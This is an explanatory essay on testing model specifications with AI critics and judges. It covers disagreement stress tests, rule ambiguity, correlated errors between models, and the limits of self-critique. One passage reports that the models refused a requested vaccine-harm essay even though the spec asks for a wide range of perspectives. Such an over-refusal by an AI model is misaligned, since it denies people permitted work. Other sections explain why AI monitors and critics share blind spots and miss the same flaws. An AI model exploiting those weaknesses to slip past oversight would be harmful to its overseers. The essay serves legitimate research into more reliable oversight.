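Zhang and colleagues give good examples, but they don't report what share of the flagged scenarios exposed a real flaw in the spec, so the method's precision is unknown. Models might also disagree for several other reasons.

The judges may have misread the spec. When a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, and Claude 4 Sonnet failed it for leaving out established science. The researchers treat such disagreements as further evidence that the spec is ambiguous. They may be right, but their argument is hard to refute if the spec is considered flawed both when the judges agree that every answer fails and when they disagree. In a blog post about the work, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the values came from conversations with Claude and that Claude models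 did most of the scoring.

Differences in training may also cause disagreement. Anthropic, Google and xAI don't train their models to follow OpenAI's rules, so disagreement among all twelve models is weak evidence about OpenAI's document. Even OpenAI's models may have learned different versions of it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead, and training can lag behind it. Some models also follow the rules less well than others. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 80% for o3, both in the stress test, and 89% for the later GPT-5 Thinking.

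Newer models would probably make disagreement more informative, because less of it would come from poor compliance. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) reports that violations of OpenAI's spec under adversarial testing fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2.

The form of the test also affects the results. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between values but also let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of answers were neutral. A test that forces a choice can therefore make a model appear to have a firm preference when it doesn't. The models in the stress test could answer freely, but many requests pushed them hard towards one side, so some of the disagreement may only reflect how they handle pressure.

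A search for disagreement between models cannot reveal a gap in a spec that every model treats the same way. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so their disagreement was low. Yet under the spec, models should present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and in a similar example in the spec, the model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. It is debatable whether the spec or the models' training is at fault.

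Such cases could outnumber the ones that disagreement reveals. Suppose all five models fail together in 5.1% of 1,000 scenarios with high disagreement and in 0.7% of the other 9,000. The high-disagreement group then contains 51 of these failures and the other group contains 63.

### Clear rules can still have holes

People and models can agree perfectly about what a rule allows and still hate the result. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, make it easy to see why. They ask a varied group of raters whether a rule permits each of a set of cases. If x is the average share of "yes" answers for a case, the disagreement about it is

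d = 4x(1 − x)

and a rule's ambiguity is the average of d over all the cases. If 15 of 30 raters think the rule permits a case, d is 1. If 24 do, it is 0.64, and if all 30 do, it is 0.

The water network's rule that every tank must stay between its limits would score 0. Its flaw is that it allows the controller to cut off the hillside district, but everyone can see that it allows this. A formal specification leaves no doubt about which trajectories it permits, so disagreement over its meaning can't reveal a missing rule. To find one, engineers would have to ask whether the outcome is acceptable.

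The measure looks useful for rules in ordinary English. Scores from simulated raters correlated with scores from real people on rules about speech at universities, the only subject area in which the researchers checked this. Asking a model directly about a rule's ambiguity failed when the researchers had worded the rule to mislead it.

### Reading the rules and patching them

Two projects from 2026 try to get from suspicion to a specific fault in the text. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, skip the models' behaviour and examine OpenAI's spec itself. They split it into 405 rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour. Two rules are inconsistent if

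- they have the same level of authority (otherwise the higher one wins);
- both apply in some possible situation; and
- no response satisfies both, even after taking into account the spec's exceptions and examples.

Comparing every pair of rules would take more than 80,000 checks, so Xie and colleagues sorted the rules into 32 groups by topic and had a model search each group. The model had to describe a concrete situation for each conflict it suspected. It reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five of them (38.5% precision). Each confirmed conflict cost $11.12.

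One of the five conflicts arises when a user asks a model to add comments to some code and return only the code, but hasn't noticed a syntax error in it. One rule forbids changing anything the user didn't ask to change, while another requires that the code run. Anyone can see the conflict by reading the two rules, so it is better evidence than a difference between models. But the method finds only conflicts between existing rules, so it can't find a missing rule, which leaves no text to examine.

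Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, use disagreement between models to improve labeling rules at Cisco. Models from different companies label the same conversations, for example as harassment or not. When the labels differ, an AI system traces the difference to part of the definition and drafts a change, which a person accepts or rejects. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about the user's intent to harass in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations when given a one-paragraph definition, and in 0.4 when given the refined definition, which is more than 300 lines long.

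Across three kinds of content, 191 disagreements remained among the strongest models. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample by hand and found that most were ambiguous cases, with each model citing a different part of the same definition. This supports the idea that disagreement points to flaws in the text, at least when the models are good at following it. Berlin and Swanda also warn that some disagreements don't reflect a gap in the text, and that biases shared by all the models wouldn't show up as disagreement. A team that patches its rules until the models agree could end up with a bad rule that all the models apply consistently.

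### Have such tests changed a model spec?

OpenAI's spec developers responded positively to the five conflicts that Xie and colleagues reported, and have begun internal discussions. One of OpenAI's usual reasons for updating the spec is ambiguity that leads to different behaviour. But OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) doesn't mention a stress test as the reason for the August 2026 update, which clarifies how models should handle false premises, among other things.

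The clearest case of tests leading to revisions used human participants. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several requests. A model applying the spec ranked the same answers, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Researchers turned some of the differences into proposed changes to the spec, and OpenAI adopted several. For one conversation, a researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but an automated method missed this. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final changes reflected what they had meant.

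### Two programs built from one standard

Mobile networks combine equipment from many companies, all of which must follow the same written standards. The 5G standards define the format of each message formally but explain in English how to handle the message. Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, searched for messages that the format allows but the English text doesn't properly cover.

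Let Δ(s, m) be the set of next states that the standard allows when equipment in state s receives message m. If the set has exactly one member, the standard determines the next state. If it is empty, the standard has a gap and needs a new rule. If it has two or more members, the standard has a fork and the existing rule must be tightened.

The researchers' software, SpecLens, prompts a model with narrow questions about each step, such as what happens if a message arrives in an unexpected state, instead of asking it to list ambiguities. With a small model, it reported 197 suspected flaws in 36 procedures. Two experts agreed that 145 were genuine, and a review of existing code confirmed another 40, for a total of 185 (94%). When two frontier models searched the standards without this guidance, only 46% of their 530 findings were genuine, and about a third were objections to choices that the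 standards leave open on purpose. A simulated critic could waste engineers' time in the same way if the engineers don't record which choices they deliberately left open.

The researchers then tested suspected flaws on OpenAirInterface and srsRAN, two programs that separate teams had built from the standards. The programs behaved differently in 60 cases, which came from runs with three models and so aren't a subset of the 197. In 32 of the 60, the programs took conflicting actions, such as one accepting a message that the other rejected.

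In one case, the network sends a base station a list of a phone's data sessions to close, one of which is no longer active. OpenAirInterface ignores that session and closes the rest, but srsRAN rejects the command and disconnects the phone.

### Why a working program is better evidence than a vote

Readers can accept that result without trusting a model's judgment, because anyone can rerun the test and see whether the phone stays connected. The programmers also made their choices while trying to build something that worked, before anyone asked them whether the standard was ambiguous. By contrast, a vote among three models only adds three more readings of the text. It would also have discarded most of the findings, because all three models in the study agreed on only 5% to 17% of the gaps.

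OpenAI's five models are in a sense five implementations of its model spec, so the stress test resembles the test on network standards. But one company trained all five, and because they follow the spec imperfectly, a difference between their answers may not come from the spec's wording. A lost connection between network devices is also obvious, whereas the stress test needs another model to judge how much two answers differ.

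The check on 5G has limits too. Two programs can differ because one has a bug, so someone still has to confirm that the standard leaves the matter open. If both teams guessed the same way, the test misses the ambiguity, and Dang and colleagues could not measure recall. The test also can't determine which behaviour is right.

### What could do the same for human values

Engineers could apply this check to a formal safety specification fairly directly. Two teams working independently could each build a controller for the water network that keeps every tank within its limits. If one controller closes the valve to the hillside district for four hours and the other spreads brief supply interruptions across the town, the specification doesn't settle something that residents care about. Comparing the controllers would expose this gap without requiring engineers to predict anyone's reaction, although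 residents would still have to decide which outcome they could accept.

Researchers could test a rule written in ordinary English by having separate groups of people apply it to the same cases without conferring. For example, two panels of nurses could each consider 50 situations covered by a hospital's rule on when a robot may wake patients, and decide whether the rule allows the robot to wake the patient and whether it should. If the panels disagree about what the rule allows, the rule is ambiguous. If they agree that it allows something it shouldn't, they have found a loophole. OpenAI's survey did only part of this, because participants ranked answers and a model applied the spec.

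Real disputes may be the closest equivalent to a dropped connection. Dong and colleagues describe work by Hall and Paschal on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and sometimes dispute whether the event in the contract happened. A model scored how clearly each contract was written. If a contract that later led to a dispute were paired with one that didn't, the scores would correctly identify the disputed one about 75% of the time. These disputes are strong evidence of unclear wording because people had money at stake and no researcher prompted them, but they come too late to protect the people who made the bets.

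## Whether different critics miss the same holes

A second critic of a safety specification helps only with holes that the first one missed. Similarly, having two teams write programs from one standard can't expose an ambiguity that both teams resolved the same way. Engineers of aircraft and railway software faced this problem decades ago, and a well-known experiment measured how bad it can be.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

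In the 1980s, two separate programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Other designs ran three or more programs and took a majority vote. This approach, called N-version programming, should be very reliable if programs written by separate teams fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

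The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If program i fails a test with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, then

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

where P(none fails) is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). With the observed failure rates, this predicts about 127 such tests in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

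Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed affected programs from both universities. For example, to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer checked whether the angle at one of the points was 0 degrees and forgot that it could also be 180. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

About half of the faults they found occurred in two or more programs. This may be because some parts of any problem are harder for everyone, or because testing removes individual slips and leaves the common misconceptions. Common misconceptions could also remain in a safety specification, since its writers will already have fixed whatever they noticed.

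In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They found 429 tests on which at least two of the 48 accepted programs failed, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs confused the smallest circle around three points with the circle that passes through all three. Even when two faulty programs were written in different languages, they often failed on exactly the same tests (81 of 146 pairs).

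Majority votes among three of these programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that program. Critics don't need to vote, because one valid objection is enough to reveal a hole, so the important measure is how often all of them miss the same one.

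### The chance that two critics both miss a hole

Suppose each of two critics misses a share p of the holes. For a hole chosen at random, let M₁ be 1 if the first critic misses it and 0 otherwise, and define M₂ in the same way for the second critic. Both variables have an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). Their covariance is P(both miss) − p², and their correlation ρ is the covariance divided by p(1 − p). Rearranging gives

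P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a general version in which the two miss rates can differ. The table shows the results when each critic misses 30% of the holes.

| Correlation between misses | Both critics miss a hole | Second critic catches a hole the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 53% |
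| 0.77 | 25% | 16% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

The last column is (1 − p)(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.25 therefore makes the second critic a quarter less likely to catch what the first one missed than if their misses were independent. Most teams could accept that reduction, but at 0.77 a second critic is hardly worth running. Both correlations come from studies of language models, though 0.77 is probably much too high.

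### How similar are models' mistakes?

Researchers measure shared error in several ways, and the results aren't comparable. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, with four options each. Each model gets 30 wrong. They are both wrong on 14, and on 8 of those they choose the same wrong answer. The correlation between their errors is (0.14 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.24. Another measure is how often they choose the same answer when both are wrong, which is 8 out of 14, or 57%.

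*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that second kind of figure. On one set of questions, given to 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. These figures show that models share misconceptions, but they don't measure how often two models fail together, so they can't serve as ρ.

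Accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a similarity measure that adjusts for chance in the same way as kappa. The two models in the example agree on 62 questions, including 54 that both get right and 8 on which they give the same wrong answer. Independent models with the same accuracy would agree on 52, so the similarity is (0.62 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.21. The full measure also uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rises as models become more capable. Kim and colleagues likewise found that more accurate models agree more on wrong answers, even when they come from different companies.

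That trend would be bad for simulated critics, but it may not hold for every task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested in all three studies.

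The 0.77 figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), in which three models forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. It is the average correlation between the models' errors, where an error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). This definition inflates the correlation because the models' errors on each question include the same outcome. For example, two forecasters who always say 50% have the same error on every question, so their errors have a correlation of 1.

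Even forecasters who guess at random can have highly correlated errors. Suppose half the outcomes are yes, which gives them a variance of 0.25, and two people make unrelated guesses with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between their errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, which is higher than the models' 0.77. So the models' correlation is not good evidence that they share mistakes. Correlating the forecasts separately for questions that ended in yes and in no would remove the problem. Kim and colleagues' correlation of about 0.65 for models rating job applicants has a similar flaw, because they subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings.

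Gorbett and colleagues avoid this flaw by measuring errors only on false statements, where the right answer is always the same. They tested 15 models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters on five sets of statements. The correlation between errors in two models' answers was about 0.25. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to judge whether a statement is true. The correlation between probes' errors was 0.28.

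Two models' answers both accepted a false statement 13.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for two probes. The probes did better only because each was more accurate. If the models' errors had been independent, their rate would still have been 9.3%, and correlation added the other 4.0 percentage points. Engineers who want fewer shared misses may therefore gain more from a more accurate critic than from a more unusual one.

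*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.39, on a task somewhat closer to a critic's. Nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the answer that most of 100 people had given counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

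A correlation between 0.25 and 0.4 is a reasonable first guess for two critics, but it could easily be too low. These tests supplied the statement to be judged, whereas a critic often has to work out for itself what could be wrong.

### Adding more critics

Two critics' misses can be correlated even if the critics have nothing in common and neither influences the other, as long as some holes are harder to find than others. Suppose half the holes are hard, and any critic misses each of them 55% of the time. The rest are easy, and a critic misses each of them 5% of the time. Each critic then misses 30% of the holes overall, and both miss about 15% of them, a correlation of 0.30.

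Another specification would give the same figures if no critic could recognise 11.3% of its holes and each critic independently missed 21.1% of the rest. Tests with one or two critics couldn't distinguish it from the specification with hard and easy holes. Further critics could find more of the hard holes, but they would never find the 11.3% that no critic can recognise.

| Number of critics | Share missed by all, if some holes are hard | Share missed by all, if some are unrecognisable |
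|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% |

The formula for two critics therefore can't predict how ten will do. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 67 models and found that, on open-ended questions in mathematics, programming and science, they all failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as pairwise correlations predicted. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model was nearly always right, even on a set of science questions that the models had sometimes all failed when no options were given. A critic's work is open-ended, so the open-ended results are more relevant.

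For votes or averages, a standard formula converts n judges with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.39, Kohli's nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If engineers investigate only the objections that most critics share, they should expect to gain very little from a large panel. Investigating any credible objection will work better, but it will also produce more false alarms.

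### Estimating how many holes are left

We can estimate how many holes two critics both missed from the overlap between their findings. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *“Not Used Elsewhere” Is Not “Unused” in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts that software engineers have used the method since work by Eick and colleagues to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

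Suppose one critic finds 20 real holes, another finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The first critic found 12 of the second critic's 15 holes, or 80%. If it found 80% of all holes, there must be 25:

estimated total = (20 × 15) / 12 = 25

The critics found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different holes, so the estimate is that two are left.

This assumes that the critics' misses are independent. If the critics tend to find the same holes, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. The next table shows the estimates from the same two lists at different correlations.

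| Correlation between misses | Total holes | Holes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 29 | 6 |
| 0.46 | 40 | 17 |

The last row describes a specification with 15 extra holes that neither critic can recognise. Those holes appear on neither list, so they don't change the estimate. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) notes that the method fails in software inspection when the lists are dependent, and that it can't give a total without an assumption the data can't test. Researchers have nevertheless used the method to estimate how complete a language model's security audit is.

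The estimate can also be too high. If one critic plays a fire officer and the other a microbiologist, they may look for such different things that their lists hardly overlap, even though together they have found nearly everything. The estimate also rises if the engineers don't realise that two objections describe the same hole in different words. If they count 10 shared holes instead of 12, the estimated total goes from 25 to 30.

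When the critics are similar and their findings are matched carefully, the estimate of remaining holes is best used as a rough minimum. A high estimate, such as 30, is a good reason to keep looking, but the true number may be higher than estimated, so even an estimate of two is a poor reason to stop.

### Do more varied critics help?

Choosing critics from different developers helps a little. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the correlation between probes' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false statements that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a team would do better to test specific pairs than to rely on choosing different developers.

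The benefit was clearer in programming. When Nogueira and colleagues took majority votes among three programs from different models, they got 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, compared with 27% for three programs from the same model. However, failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows. Holes in a specification are also likely to involve unusual cases, so tests on ordinary cases may make critics look more independent than they are.

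In a small test by Zietsman, using another developer's model helped catch one error but not another. Four models, two of them built on Claude, each reviewed the program with the swapped fuel reserves five times. Gemini caught the error every time and the other three never did. Another program broke a medical records rule that the code for the cause of an injury, such as a fall, can't be the main diagnosis. All four models missed this in all 20 reviews.

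Giving one model several different prompts is cheaper, but the evidence that it helps is weaker. Mixing three prompting styles barely changed the gain from voting in Nogueira and colleagues' experiments, and Kohli found almost the same effective number of judges with each of three prompts. But these prompts changed the wording or the style of reasoning. Nobody asked the models to consider the problem as a fire officer or a parent, which is what a simulated critic would do.

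A role could help a critic notice something it would otherwise miss, such as the hydrants, but it can't supply a rule that the model never learned. It also may not widen the narrow spread of simulated opinions. Engineers could measure the effect of roles by planting holes in a specification and comparing how many a critic finds in five roles with how many it finds in five runs without a role.

There is a better case for including people, but it is weaker than it looks. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. But the answers treated as correct came from a majority of the annotators, so a mistake that most of them made wouldn't count as a mistake. This makes people's errors look more independent than they are. Knight and Leveson's students also made many of the same mistakes as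 each other.

A human reviewer can be valuable even with low recall. Suppose a model critic misses 30% of the holes. Adding a second model that also misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.39 between their misses, leaves about 17% of the holes unfound. Adding a person who misses 60% would leave 18% if their misses were unrelated to the first model's. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of reviewers of scientific papers, one AI reviewer found 64% of the serious flaws on a pooled list, and human reviews found 31%. The human reviews could still add to the AI's, depending on which flaws they found.

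People's misses may well be related to models' misses, since models learn from what people write. Spiro found that models' forecasts were most biased on the topics where people's forecasts had been most biased before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87. This evidence is weak because it covers only five topics and both biases are again calculated from the same outcomes. But a mixed panel could certainly miss a harm that people would not notice either.

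The remaining option is to look for signs that two models are making the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector that takes statements both models accept and ranks them by how likely they are to be false. On data like its training data, it ranked a false statement above a true one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Engineers most need the detector for unfamiliar outcomes, but on unfamiliar datasets the figure fell to 64–66%, and for some pairs of models it was worse than guessing.

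Giving the detector both models' internal activity also worked no better than giving it only the better model's. A probe trained just to tell true statements from false ones did better than either. So the detector was mostly finding statements that a more accurate model would have rejected, which is another reason to work on better critics.

An easier check, which doesn't require knowing the right answer, is to look for contradictions. Engineers could ask each critic separately whether most residents would accept an outcome and whether most would not. A critic that answers yes to both must be wrong once, and if two critics both do this, they share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the false statements that two models both accepted, depending on the dataset. The check can't detect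 the remaining cases, in which at least one model was consistently wrong.

### When one model writes and criticizes the specification

A team that uses a model to draft its specification may find it convenient to have the same model criticize the draft. The model has already missed every hole in that draft once, so its value as a critic depends on how likely it is to catch a hole it missed while drafting. If it overlooks 30% of the necessary rules both when drafting and when criticizing, that chance is 70% if its misses in the two roles are independent, but only 35% if they have a correlation of 0.5.

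Models miss errors partly because of how they receive the draft. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, 14 older models without extended reasoning corrected the error 64.5% less often when it was in their own answer. For example, a model that corrected 80% of users' errors would correct about 28% of its own. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap.

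This suggests that engineers should start a new conversation and present the draft as someone else's work, though doing so may achieve little. When Tsui took errors that models had actually made, rather than planted ones, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Planted errors are often ones the model would never have made, so it can recognise them easily, whereas it may have left a rule out of a specification because it doesn't know the rule.

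Models also tend to give higher scores to models that make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this pattern when they had nine models judge the answers of others without a list of correct answers, and it remained after they allowed for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%.

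A critic model from another company may have different blind spots, but as Zietsman points out, it still needs something outside the draft to check the draft against. For the water network, that could be the fire service's requirements and past complaints.
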